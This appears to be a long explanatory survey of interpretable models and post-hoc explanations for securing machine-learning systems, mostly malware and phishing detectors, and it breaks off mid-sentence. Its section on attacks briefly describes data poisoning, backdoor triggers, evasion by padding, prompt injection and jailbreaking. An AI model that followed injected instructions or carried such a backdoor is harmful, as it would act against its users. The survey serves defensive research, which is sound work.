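# Interpretable models and post-hoc explanations in the security of machine-learning systems

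## What interpretable models and post-hoc explanations are, and when each is used

Machine learning is a way of building software by fitting it to examples instead of writing out its rules. To build a malware detector, a developer collects files that analysts have labelled harmful or harmless. A training algorithm then adjusts the numbers inside a mathematical function, the model, until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. Security teams use models like this to detect malware, phishing and network intrusions. Attackers also target the models, since an attacker who can fool the malware detector may not need to break in some other way. Anyone defending such a system eventually needs to know why the model gave a particular output. The output of a large neural network depends on millions or billions of numbers acting together, so reading the numbers does not explain it.

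Developers can build an interpretable model, whose own structure a person can read and check, or they can train an opaque model, often called a black box, and then apply a separate method that produces a post-hoc explanation of its behaviour. Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2020), in *Interpretability and Explainability*, found no agreed definition of interpretability among machine-learning researchers, many of whom treat "interpretable" and "explainable" as synonyms. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, distinguishes the two terms more sharply and argues against explaining black boxes where an interpretable model would do.

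### What a person reads in each case

For Rudin, an interpretable model is usually one whose form is constrained so that it is useful to somebody or respects what experts know about the field. The simplest example is a short rule list. A toy mail filter might flag a message if its link leads to a web domain less than a week old, otherwise flag it if the attachment is a program disguised as a document, and otherwise let it pass. Anyone who reads these rules can tell what the filter will do with any message, and can see that an attacker could evade the first rule by registering a domain and waiting eight days. A small linear model is nearly as easy to read. It multiplies each input feature by a weight, adds the results, and raises an alert when the total w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ passes a threshold.

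A model's size affects how interpretable it is as much as its form does. Marcinkevičs and Vogt cite Zachary Lipton's observation that a linear model with very many inputs is no easier to understand than a compact neural network. The inputs must also mean something to the person reading the model. In *SoK*, a survey of explainable machine learning in computer security, Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2022) found studies that had replaced feature names with integers, which turns a readable model back into a black box. Some designs also look more readable than they are. Attention weights, the numbers in many language models that set how much each word draws on the others, once seemed to offer a built-in explanation, but researchers who tested them reached contradictory conclusions. In *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021) therefore repeat a warning from earlier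 work that inherent interpretability is "merely a claim that needs to be verified".

Post-hoc explanations of the malware detector can take several forms. A surrogate model is a simple model, such as a small decision tree, that a developer fits to imitate the detector's outputs and reads in its place. A feature attribution scores each part of the file by how much it contributed to the verdict. A counterfactual is a version of the file, changed as little as possible, that would have received the opposite verdict. Most of these methods work on any kind of model because they require little more than the ability to feed it inputs and record its outputs.

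Post-hoc explanations may have limited faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model computes. Rudin argues that none can be perfectly faithful, because one that was would equal the original model and make it unnecessary. This argument applies most strongly to surrogates for a whole model. A narrower statement, such as that removing one string from a file would change the verdict, can be entirely true while leaving out nearly everything else about the model. Even a surrogate that matches the model's outputs may not be faithful. In Rudin's example, a model uses age and criminal history to predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Both factors correlate with race in the data, so a surrogate built on race could match many of the predictions and still give a false account of how the model makes them.

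Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one decision, such as why a detector flagged a particular file. A global explanation covers the whole model, including what it looks for in any file. An interpretable model supplies both, since a reader can trace one input through the rules or read all the rules. Post-hoc methods usually supply one or the other. In security, an analyst investigating an alert needs a local explanation, while a developer deciding whether to release the model needs a global one, because even many good local explanations may miss the one kind of input an attacker will choose. Madsen and colleagues add an intermediate scope, which covers everything the model puts in one output class, such as all the files it classifies as ransomware.

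### The attacks

Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sort attacks on machine-learning systems partly by when they happen. In a poisoning attack, which happens during training, the attacker tampers with the training data or the model's parameters to change what the model learns. An attacker can use poisoning to plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a chosen trigger, such as a small square of white pixels in an image. The model then gives the output the attacker wants. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the input rather than the model, for example by altering a malicious file until the detector misclassifies it. In model extraction, the attacker works out a model's design or parameters, typically by sending it queries and studying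 the answers.

Two further attacks, prompt injection and jailbreaking, target language models. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them against its user's wishes. Vassilev and colleagues call this indirect prompt injection and distinguish it from the direct form, in which the user types the hostile instructions. In jailbreaking, the user is the attacker and writes a prompt that gets the model to do what its safeguards should prevent.

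The link between these attacks and readability is clearest for backdoors. Vassilev and colleagues warn that organisations may be unable to audit a model's weights, the numbers set during training, the way they can often audit open-source software. An interpretable model, such as a list of rules, is easier to audit because a reviewer can see any rule an attacker has planted, though the reviewer may still mistake it for a legitimate one.

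### From design to incident

Security agencies organise their advice around a system's life cycle. The British and American cyber security agencies, NCSC and CISA, published *Guidelines for secure AI system development* with partners from other countries in 2023. It has four stages: design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, adds the end of a system's life as a fifth. It places testing under development and the monitoring of behaviour under maintenance. Here it helps to separate training from testing and to treat the security incident as a separate stage.

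Developers choose what kind of model to build at the design stage. NCSC and CISA advise them to consider how well they will be able to interpret and explain the model's outputs for debugging, audit or regulatory compliance, and note that simpler, more transparent models may have benefits over large, complex ones. A team that wants an interpretable model, such as a rule list, should choose it at this stage, because switching after training an opaque network means starting again. Post-hoc methods cannot be used until there is a model to explain.

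Poisoning is the main danger during training. A team with an interpretable model can read each version, remove any rule that makes no sense, and look for the data that produced it, while a team with an opaque model can run attribution methods on its trial versions. Both kinds of inspection continue in testing. Reviewers can read a rule list and consider what kinds of attack the rules would miss. If the model is a neural network, they can use feature attributions to look for shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but have no real connection with it. Accuracy figures will not reveal a shortcut if the test data contain it too.

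After deployment, the model processes live inputs, and attackers may try evasion, extraction, prompt injection or a jailbreak. When a rule list raises an alert, the analyst can see the reason from the rule that fired. With an opaque detector, the analyst needs a post-hoc explanation to judge the alert quickly. Defenders can also apply explanation methods to incoming inputs to find cases where the model relies on something unusual.

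After an attack gets through or the model fails in some other harmful way, investigators have to establish why. If the model was opaque, they can only get a post-hoc explanation, because the model has already made the decision. Madsen and colleagues consider methods that can explain a model after the fact particularly valuable for legal proceedings. Nadeem and colleagues report that courts do not admit a model's output as evidence unless a forensic analyst can justify how it bears on the case.

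The two approaches are usually divided along this life cycle. Developers use interpretable design before release to prevent problems, and post-hoc explanation to debug, detect attacks and investigate what went wrong. Madsen and colleagues describe this split between proactive and retroactive use as standard in the literature. Versions of it also appear outside language technology. *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* (2025) cites an earlier scheme that assigns the two approaches to different stages of a data-science project, and ETSI separates static from run-time explicability.

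Interpretable models suit prevention because reading a model before release covers inputs that no tester has tried, whereas an investigator needs a post-hoc method that works on whatever model is running. Madsen and colleagues also point out that building interpretability into a model is difficult, depends heavily on the task and rarely happens in industry, while a post-hoc method cannot harm the performance of a finished model. Rudin argues that using a post-hoc method may not save work, since a team with an opaque model and an explanation of it has two models to troubleshoot.

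### Where the division blurs

The term "post-hoc" causes some of the confusion because it means after training, not after release. Much explanation work happens between the two, which may be weeks or months apart. Madsen and colleagues give the example of banking regulators, who have long assessed the quality of models after banks build them, and post-hoc methods fit into that routine. In security, model builders use post-hoc methods for prevention when they run attribution methods during validation to check that a detector uses sensible features, as Nadeem and colleagues do with a detector of botnet traffic.

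Interpretable models are often used in live operation. *SoK*, the final version of the survey by Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2023), describes several in the form of automata, which are diagrams of states with arrows for the events that lead from one state to the next. One system learns an automaton from intrusion alerts and uses it to draw graphs of the routes attackers took through a network, so that analysts can pick out the urgent ones. Another group learned an automaton from the traffic of a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to understand how its operators sent it commands. In both cases, analysts read the model to understand an attack, not to check the model before release.

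Probes are harder to classify as interpretable models or post-hoc explanations. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to detect one property from a neural network's activations, the numbers the network computes internally while processing an input. For example, a defender might record a language model's activations on emails with and without hidden instructions, then train a probe to tell the two apart. The probe is often a linear model, a type that counts as readable. But its inputs may be thousands of unnamed activations, so it has much the same problem as the detector with integers for feature names, and the network itself remains opaque. Madsen and colleagues accordingly list probes among the post-hoc methods.

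Other work starts with a post-hoc explanation and ends with an interpretable model. The 2023 version of the survey includes a project that extracted rules from a trained neural network and installed them in an expert system, a program that reasons from written rules, which then classified new malware and phishing incidents by itself. As an explanation of the network, the rule set was a surrogate and might not have been faithful to it. Once the rule set made the decisions, it was an interpretable model, and understanding its verdicts no longer depended on whether it matched the network. Timing is therefore a poor guide to which approach a team is using. A safer test is whether what a person reads is also what makes the decisions. If so, the remaining concern is whether the person understands it correctly; otherwise, someone has to show that the two correspond.

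The approaches can also support each other. Madsen and colleagues note that post-hoc methods often work on interpretable models too, and that agreement between the two explanations makes both somewhat more credible. Nadeem and colleagues suggest using a black box as a benchmark when looking for a better interpretable model, and using post-hoc explanations to indicate which features that model should use. They regard the two approaches as complementary, a milder position than Rudin's, although they too advise choosing an interpretable model where possible.

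### Who uses explanations, and what researchers had studied by 2022

Nadeem and colleagues distinguish three parties who want explanations for different reasons. Model users work with the output of a deployed model, such as a malware analyst who wants to know why the detector flagged a file. Model designers build and maintain the system, and use explanations to check that it works as intended and that the explanations are sound. Adversaries use explanations to find weaknesses in a model, or attack the explanation method so that it produces misleading explanations. An explanation that suits a designer may be too technical for a user, and an adversary may be able to see anything a user can see.

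In the 2022 version of the survey, Nadeem and colleagues selected 74 studies from more than 300 papers and sorted them by purpose. Over 48% aimed to support decisions by helping model users act on a model's output. Only 14% of the studies tested explanations on people. The final version covered 75 studies and revised the categories, which put the share devoted to assisting users at 58%. The share that tested explanations on people was still 14%, with a median of eight participants per user study. Only 22.3% of the studies supported model designers, and 25.9% used interpretable models.

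Nadeem and colleagues chose representative work from each problem area, so these percentages describe their selection rather than the whole field. The shift from 48% to 58% suggests how much the figures depend on how the categories are defined. The figure for user studies remained low after the revision, and it matters more because most of this research is meant to help people who, for the most part, never tried it. The survey also predates the spread of language models into everyday software, and it covers evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks but not prompt injection or jailbreaks.

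The preference for post-hoc methods has lasted. *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications* (2026) describes earlier security work as largely post-hoc and proposes a neural network, XSEC, that scores its input features without a separate analysis afterwards.

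## Simple models whose behaviour can be checked before release

Suppose a developer has trained a small linear model to detect malicious Android apps. An app gets 3 points if it sends text messages, 2 if it reads the phone's identity number and 1 if it starts by itself when the phone restarts. It loses 3 points if it contains a popular maps library, because in the training data that library appeared mostly in harmless apps. The detector flags any app that scores above 3.5.

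A malicious app with all three suspicious features scores 6, so the detector flags it. If its author adds the maps library without using it, the score falls to 3 and the app passes, even though the malware still does everything it did before.

### What a reviewer can establish by reading

A reviewer can find this weakness without testing any apps. No app can score more than 6, and the maps library subtracts 3 from the score, so no app that contains the library can reach the threshold. A malware author can therefore evade the detector by adding the library to any app it flags. Testing could easily miss this weakness because malware collected before release may rarely contain the library.

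The same detector can be written as a rule list. An app that contains the maps library passes. Any other app is flagged if it sends text messages and does at least one of the other two suspicious things, and passes otherwise. These rules give the same verdict as the weights for all sixteen combinations of the four features. They make the hole more obvious because the first rule is an unconditional pass, though the weights make it easier to see how far an app is from the threshold. A small decision tree, which asks one question at each branch and gives a verdict at the end of each path, could represent the same rules. Its reviewer would check whether an attacker could easily make a malicious app follow any path that ends in a pass.

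An additive model extends the linear model to features that take many values. It replaces each weight with a curve that gives the points for each value of the feature, and adds the points from all the features to get the score. If the curve for network connections rises up to twenty connections and then falls, the reviewer can see that malware already opening twenty could lower its score by opening more. An attacker who changes only one feature can lower the score by at most the difference between the highest and lowest values on that feature's curve.

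For a linear model with yes-or-no features, the best possible attack is also simple to work out. The attacker makes the available changes in order of how much each lowers the score, starting with the largest reduction. If the app is still above the threshold after two changes, this proves that no other pair of changes would have worked. The proof covers only attacks that act through the listed features.

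### A full-sized linear detector

*Drebin* (Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues, 2014) describes a real detector built on the same principle. The detector reads an app's code and its manifest, the file that declares its permissions and components, without running the app. It collects strings such as permissions, calls to system functions and network addresses. The dataset contained about 545,000 of these strings. A training method called a linear support vector machine gives each string a weight, and an app's score is the sum of the weights of the strings it contains. For each detection, Drebin picks out the strings with the largest weights and describes them in short sentences for the phone's owner.

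Arp and colleagues tested Drebin on 123,453 harmless and 5,560 malicious apps from 2010 to 2012. It detected 94% of the malware at a false positive rate of 1%, compared with 10% to 50% for earlier methods. Only one of ten commercial virus scanners did better. The test was fairly easy, because a random split put apps from the same period and the same malware families in both the training and test sets. Drebin had trouble detecting a family when the training data contained no examples of it, but ten examples were enough to raise average detection by more than 25%.

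Many of the weights make sense to somebody who knows the malware. For FakeInstaller, a family that sends expensive text messages, the two largest belong to a function that sends texts (1.12) and the permission to send them (0.84). But for GoldDream, which steals data, the second-largest weight (0.93) belongs to the name of the server that received the stolen data, and an attacker can easily move to another server. A reviewer who sorts the weights can catch cases like this, but nobody will read all 545,000, and an attacker can combine many small weights from the middle of the list.

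### Removing the benefit of harmless additions

Attackers have long padded malicious content with harmless content. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, trace the method back more than twenty years to spam that contained words typical of legitimate mail. Researchers later used padding to evade the phishing-page classifier in Google's Chrome browser, and to cut one PDF malware detector's scores from nearly 100% to a median of about 33%. A model that adds up weights is vulnerable to padding because harmless evidence can cancel out harmful evidence that is still present.

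A monotone classifier prevents this evasion because its score can never fall when a feature increases: if every feature of x′ is at least as large as the same feature of x, then f(x) ≤ f(x′). Deleting the weight of −3 makes the toy detector monotone, and the malware then scores 6 with or without the maps library. A developer can check that a linear model is monotone by confirming that it has no negative weights.

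The change can make the detector flag harmless apps. For example, a harmless ticket app that sends text messages, reads the phone's identity number and shows a map would score 2 on the original detector and pass, but it would score 5 on the monotone version, which would flag it. The developer can raise the threshold to reduce such false alarms, but more malware will then pass.

Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, measured this loss on 1.1 million Windows programs. They first determined the direction in which an attacker could easily change each kind of feature. For example, an attacker can easily import an extra software library, but removing one that the malware uses may break it. They dropped features that an attacker could set at will, such as the network addresses a program contacts, and kept all or part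 of eight of the thirteen feature categories, or about 100,000 of 200,000 features.

Incer and colleagues also redesigned some features to fit the constraint. They merged all the packer features into one that records whether the program uses any packer (a tool that hides a program's contents), because an attacker can switch from one packer to another. They also reversed the digital-signature feature, so it is 1 when a trusted signature is missing.

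Incer and colleagues trained on older programs and tested on newer ones at five dates. On average, the monotone classifier detected 61.9% of malware at a false positive rate of 1.0%, compared with 74.6% at 0.9% for an ordinary classifier with all the features. They call the difference of about 13 percentage points the cost of security. But the monotone classifier was constrained and also used fewer features, so the experiment does not show how much of the loss came from each.

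The guarantee also applies only to malware that the classifier flags in its original form, and both classifiers got worse at flagging malware over time. When they were trained on data up to March 2013 and tested on programs from June 2014, the monotone classifier detected 44.3% of the malware and the ordinary one 46.6%, so the ordinary one had lost most of its advantage. Both had false positive rates of about 4%.

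A defender can run a monotone classifier alongside an ordinary one. When Incer and colleagues flagged a program if either classifier did, they detected 73% of malware at a false positive rate of about 1%. The monotone classifier accounted for 56%, which an attacker limited to the easy changes could not evade. Microsoft adopted a similar approach in its Defender antivirus in late 2018, using monotone versions of logistic regression, a kind of linear model. These detect less malware overall than the ordinary models running beside them, but each month, on about 200,000 devices, one of them blocks malware that the other models miss.

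Microsoft's models do not use digital signatures because criminals have obtained valid ones, sometimes by impersonating real businesses. LockerGoga, a ransomware family that appeared in 2019, carried such a signature. Incer and colleagues had assumed that malware could not get a trusted signature, although they counted as trusted only well-known signers they had checked by hand. Testing the classifier's monotonicity cannot show whether that assumption is safe, because its safety depends on what attackers can do.

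The constraint also suits detectors that monitor programs as they run. In *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection*, each new line in a program's activity log can only raise the estimated probability that the program is malicious. A program therefore cannot lower this estimate by following a suspicious action with harmless ones.

### Spreading the weights

A malware author can still evade the monotone toy detector by removing the text-message feature, which lowers the score from 6 to 3 and lets the app pass. Removing features is usually harder than adding them, since malware may depend on them. For example, malware that earns money from premium-rate texts has to send those texts. The author could encrypt the code that sends texts to hide it from the detector, but this takes work, may add new suspicious features, and can crash the app if done wrong.

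Giving each of the three suspicious features a weight of 2 makes the attack harder. The malware still scores 6, but removing any one feature leaves 4, which is above the threshold of 3.5, so the attacker must remove two.

| App | Original weights | Monotone (3, 2, 1) | Monotone and even (2, 2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware with all three suspicious features | 6, flagged | 6, flagged | 6, flagged |
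| The same malware with the maps library added | 3, passes | 6, flagged | 6, flagged |
| The same malware without text messages | 3, passes | 3, passes | 4, flagged |
| The same malware with only the self-start feature left | 1, passes | 1, passes | 2, passes |
| Harmless ticket app | 2, passes | 5, flagged | 4, flagged |

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, worked out the general rule. If an attacker changes K features, the average fall in score per change cannot exceed the average of the K largest weights, ignoring their signs. That average in turn cannot exceed the single largest weight:

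(f(x) − f(x′)) / K ≤ (|w₍₁₎| + … + |w₍K₎|) / K ≤ max |wⱼ|

Capping the largest weight therefore limits the effect of any one change. Demontis and colleagues trained a support vector machine with an upper and a lower bound on every weight. They chose the bounds by measuring ordinary accuracy and accuracy under simulated attack.

They tested the model with bounded weights on Drebin's data, using the 10,000 most informative features and an attacker who knew every weight. At a 1% false positive rate, the standard model's detection rate fell to 60% after the attacker changed two features in each malicious app, while the bounded model's fell to 60% only after the attacker changed fifteen. The bounded model's largest weight averaged 0.5, whereas changing a single feature could lower the standard model's score by about 2.5. Without an attack, the bounded model detected only slightly less malware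 than the standard model.

Demontis and colleagues allowed negative weights, so an attacker could still add harmless features. After many changes, the malware's list of features was almost the same as a harmless app's. They point out that no learning algorithm can then separate the two, and that the remedy is to choose features that are harder to manipulate. But a version they trained only on manifest features, which attackers cannot easily remove, detected significantly less malware even without an attack.

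Demontis and colleagues describe a trade-off between security and sparsity. Models with thousands of small weights are harder to evade than models with a few large ones, but they are also harder to read. This is in tension with the usual advice on readable models, which is to use as few features as possible.

### Proving properties of larger models

Both constraints so far are easy to check in a linear model. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, extended the approach to models made of many rules, and to a wider set of guarantees. Most earlier work had checked whether small changes could alter the verdict on particular test samples. Chen and colleagues wanted guarantees for every possible input, because in security the inputs change after release and attackers help to choose them. They defined five properties:

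- Monotonicity: raising a chosen feature never lowers the score, or, for some features, never raises it.
- Stability: changing a chosen feature moves the score by no more than a fixed amount. For text messages in the first toy detector, that amount is 3.
- High confidence: if the model is very sure that something is malicious, changing a cheap feature cannot reverse the verdict. Suppose self-starting, worth 1 point, is the only cheap feature in the monotone toy detector. Any app that scores above 4.5 is then safe from evasion.
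- Redundancy: to reverse a confident verdict, an attacker must change cheap features from several different groups at once.
- Small neighbourhood: small changes to all the features together cause only a limited change in the score.

Someone has to decide which features are cheap to fake. To do this for a detector of Twitter spam accounts, Chen and colleagues studied 6,125 advertisements for accounts on an underground forum. Accounts with names of up to four characters cost $1,598 on average, compared with $298 for longer names, and prices also rose with the number of followers. They therefore let a large following lower an account's spam score, since a spammer would have to pay for it. A detector can still use evidence of innocence if it is expensive to fake, which avoids some of the drawback that the ticket app illustrates.

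The model is a sum of rules, each of which adds or subtracts points when its conditions hold. During training, a program called a solver searches for a pair of inputs that breaks a required property. In one example, a detector of web pages that secretly mine cryptocurrency gave a page a lower score with three background processes than with one. For each pair the solver finds, the training algorithm adds a constraint that rules it out, adjusts the model and runs the solver again. When the solver proves that no such pair remains, the property holds for every input. The same check works on decision trees, because each path through a tree is a rule.

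The table gives the results for 4,000 Twitter accounts in the test set. XGBoost, the ordinary model in the comparison, trains small decision trees one after another and adds up their outputs. Each tree is trained to correct the errors of those before it.

| Model | Spam accounts detected | False positive rate | Properties verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 87.0% | 2.3% | None |
| Monotone XGBoost | 86.7% | 2.7% | Monotonicity |
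| Linear model without negative weights | 70.1% | 2.4% | Monotonicity, small neighbourhood |
| Rule model of Chen and colleagues | 81.6% | 2.4% | All five |

Monotonicity reduced XGBoost's performance very little here, much less than the 13 points that Incer and colleagues lost. Chen and colleagues kept all fifteen features and constrained only six of them, which probably explains much of the difference. The linear model, the easiest of the four to read, did far worse. On a larger dataset of spam links, its false positive rate was 18.6%, compared with 1.7% for monotone XGBoost.

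With the full set of four properties enforced on the cryptocurrency-mining pages, the rule model kept its detection rate of 100%, but its false positive rate rose from 0.3% to 3.2%. Training took a median of 25 minutes on the smallest dataset and three days on the largest, compared with about a minute for ordinary XGBoost. The method may also fail to find a model that satisfies all the properties, although it succeeded in these experiments.

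Other researchers have changed how the trees learn. An ordinary training algorithm chooses the question at each branch that best separates the training samples, even if many malicious samples fall only just on the malicious side, where an attacker can nudge them across. Robust training assumes that an attacker can move samples near the boundary, and chooses the question that works best after the most damaging moves. *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models* (2025) cites a 2020 example, Treant, which trains "evasion-aware" trees.

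A single small decision tree is easy to check because each path covers a simple range of values for each feature. Hundreds of trees added together divide the inputs into too many regions for a person to go through. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) deals with the computation needed to train robust trees, and *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (2026) proposes a symbolic method for measuring how sensitive a collection of trees is.

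### Why readable models are not automatically robust

The first toy detector is completely readable, but adding a single library defeats it. Nobody could read all 1,000 trees in the monotone classifier of Incer and colleagues, but its monotonicity constraint ensures that no number of harmless additions will defeat it.

MalSets, the detector that Herzog and colleagues introduced in November 2026, separates the two even further. A neural network converts each string in an Android app into a list of numbers. For each position in the list, MalSets keeps the largest number that any string produced, whereas Drebin adds up the contributions. Adding a string can raise a maximum but cannot lower it. A monotone final stage then turns the maxima into a score, so adding a string cannot lower the score either. If the toy detector took the largest weight in the app instead of the sum, the malware would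 score 3 both before and after its author added the maps library.

Herzog and colleagues tested MalSets over a 30-month period, using data from a collection of 224,965 Google Play apps. None of five families of attack that add content evaded it, including attacks designed with full knowledge of the model. Unlike earlier monotone detectors, it also matched the best ordinary detectors when there was no attack. The tests did not cover attacks that remove or obfuscate content, which are harder against models with evenly spread weights, so these attacks may still work against MalSets. Reviewers also cannot read MalSets the way they can read a list of weights.

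Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, prove that if an attacker's changes can only increase the features and the classifier is monotone, no such change can turn a malicious verdict into a harmless one. They also prove that, conversely, any detector that resists a given set of changes can be rewritten as a monotone classifier on suitably transformed features. The second proof builds the transformation from the robust detector's own scores, so it doesn't help anyone find a robust detector.

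People need to understand the features to make the constraint work. Gimenez and colleagues give the example of a feature that records the proportion of a file's readable text made up of a particular character. Even an attacker who cannot delete any of the text can lower this proportion by adding more, so a monotone classifier using the feature would not be safe. Another attacker might replace one Windows function for opening files with an equivalent one, which lowers one count and raises another. Counting both functions together solves that problem, much as Incer and colleagues did with packers.

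Gimenez and colleagues also built a system, ERDALT, that learns such combinations from examples of attacks, but its protection is only as complete as the examples. A reviewer who can read the features might notice a substitution missing from the examples. A solver cannot find the omission, because it only proves properties that someone has written down.

### Rudin's case and the dispute over accuracy

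Rudin's case against black boxes in high-stakes decisions depends on readable models not being much less accurate, because otherwise a hospital or a court might reasonably accept an opaque one. Rudin calls it a myth that a trade-off between accuracy and readability is inevitable, particularly for structured data, meaning tables whose columns have a clear meaning, such as age or number of arrests.

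Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 inputs. An algorithm called CORELS produced a list of three rules, based on age, sex and previous offences, that was about as accurate on data from one Florida county. A short list also gives staff fewer chances to make clerical mistakes. If each of 130 answers has a 1% chance of being entered wrongly, most questionnaires will contain at least one error.

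Rudin also argues that reading a model can make it more accurate. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team made larger gains by reading the models to find and correct problems in the data. A comparison on a fixed dataset doesn't measure this benefit. Rudin proposes that governments forbid black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions where an equally accurate interpretable model exists, or at least make organisations report how accurate interpretable alternatives are.

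Recent comparisons support Rudin on structured data, provided the interpretable model is a good one. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compared six methods on 40 datasets using AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The explainable boosting machine, an additive model, averaged 0.9188, compared with 0.9174 for LightGBM and 0.9168 for XGBoost, two leading black boxes. Its small lead came from the 16 synthetic datasets. On the 24 real ones, LightGBM averaged about 0.001 higher, a difference that would rarely justify using an opaque model. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) likewise describes the explainable boosting machine as competitive with XGBoost on several standard datasets.

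Simpler models can perform much worse than complex ones. In *XNNTab* (2025), logistic regression came close to XGBoost on some datasets but scored 0.358 against 0.974 on another, where 1 is perfect. A single decision tree scored 0.932 on the same data, so the problem there was the linear form, not readability. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those designed to produce sparse, or very compact, models took significantly longer to train. Rudin accepts that such models need more computation and expertise, but considers a flawed decision worse.

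These averages do not reflect one security problem. CORELS limits the length of its list by keeping a rule only if it reduces errors by more than a set amount. If that amount is 1% of the training samples, the algorithm will leave out a rule that catches a malware family making up 0.5% of them, however dangerous the family is. The short list may be nearly as accurate as a long one and still leave attackers a malware family that it never detects. This risk and the findings of Demontis and colleagues on sparsity are reasons for security teams to be wary of the shortest model that performs well. A later section covers the separate dispute over whether publishing a readable model also helps attackers.

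Rudin's position is harder to defend for raw data such as images. A single pixel means little by itself, so a reviewer would learn almost nothing from a list of pixel weights. Rudin acknowledges that deep learning has a large advantage in computer vision and that interpretability is harder to define there, but argues that developers can build some interpretability into neural networks without losing accuracy.

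Malware detectors avoid part of this problem by extracting named features from a program as input to the model. But Drebin misses code that an app downloads or decrypts while running, and a fixed list of strings goes out of date. In the Google Play data that Herzog and colleagues used, 85% of the distinct strings in the test period had never appeared in the training year. A list of 10,000 strings, the size that many detectors use, covered a median of only 27% of the strings in an app. MalSets can use the rest because its neural network accepts any string, but the network converts each string into numbers that have no names for a reviewer to read.

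## Neural networks built so that their workings can be read

Researchers have tried to make neural networks like the one in MalSets more readable by naming some of their internal numbers and by removing most of their connections. Training a network to resist attack also makes its reactions to an image easier to recognise, as a by-product. Of the three methods, only this training has repeatedly made models harder to fool.

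### Decisions that pass through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model makes a prediction in two steps. A neural network, g, takes the raw input x and estimates how likely each concept on a fixed list is to be present. A second and usually much smaller model, f, computes the prediction from those estimates alone, so ŷ = f(g(x)). In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) built one that detects phishing emails from six concepts, including time pressure and a request to reply. It classified 92.3% of test emails correctly. Its second step is a linear model, so a reviewer can read the weight on time pressure, as in Drebin. The first step is still opaque, so the reviewer has to trust its estimate of whether an email applies time pressure.

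Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, showed that developers can convert an ordinary network by resizing one layer to hold one number per concept and penalising wrong concepts during training. This requires training examples with labels for the concepts as well as the verdict. Koh and colleagues trained the two steps in three ways. In independent training, f learns from the true concept labels. In sequential training, g learns first and f then learns from its estimates. Joint training adjusts both at once to minimise

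L(verdict) + λ · L(concepts)

where each L measures errors and a larger λ puts more emphasis on the concepts. On a test with 200 bird species, the joint model misclassified 19.9% of photographs and the independent one 24.0%, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network. All three bottleneck models graded arthritis in knee X-rays at least as accurately as an ordinary network.

An operator who disagrees with the model's value for a concept can overwrite it, and f then recalculates the verdict. Suppose a phishing model adds 2 points for time pressure and 2 for a request to open an attachment, and flags emails that score above 3. If it misses the time pressure in an email with both, the email scores 2 and passes. An analyst who marks time pressure as present raises the score to 4, and the model flags the email. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections with radiologists' readings. Correcting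 two of the ten X-ray concepts cut the typical error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3 on a severity scale from 0 to 3. But in a joint model with a very small λ, corrections slightly increased the error, because the model's concepts no longer matched the labels well.

Bogani and colleagues tested their phishing model on 363 people recruited online, who each judged ten emails. Participants were right 76% of the time without help, 81% when they saw the model's verdict, and 83% when they also saw the concepts. The last increase was not statistically significant. On emails that the model misclassified, however, people who saw the concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the verdict. That result matters for security because a successful evasion attack also produces a wrong verdict, although none of the errors in this study came from attacks.

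Letting people correct the concepts brought no further gain on emails. In a second experiment, with photographs of two sparrow species, people were right on 88% of the photographs where they changed a concept and 79% of the others. Bogani and colleagues attribute the contrast partly to the concepts, because people agree more easily on whether a bird has a striped chest than on whether an email conveys time pressure. Most concepts in phishing detection are also relatively hard to agree on.

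A bottleneck can also make a model rely less on a shortcut. Koh and colleagues pasted birds onto new backgrounds, so that each species appeared in one kind of place during training and a different kind in the test. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of the test images, while the joint and independent models misclassified 48.2%. The background is a poor guide to whether a bird has black wings, because many species have them and so they appear against many backgrounds. The protection depends on the choice of concepts. If every training email with time pressure had come from the same mail service, the phishing model could still learn to detect time pressure by recognising the service.

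### Information that leaks through the concepts

A value named after a concept may carry information beyond what its name suggests. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and Bhatt, 2021) used post-hoc explanations to see which parts of an image the concepts depended on, and found that those parts did not correspond to anything meaningful.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, used handwritten digits to demonstrate the problem. They trained a model to tell odd digits from even ones using only two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five", and removed every four and five from the data. The true answer to both was therefore always no, so the model should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time. The model's first step gives each concept a probability, and a digit that looks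 slightly like a four might get 3% where another gets 0.1%. The second step, which predicts odd or even from those probabilities, learned to use these small differences. This happened even though Mahinpei and colleagues had trained the first step separately, before introducing the odd-or-even task.

This is called leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines one form of it as

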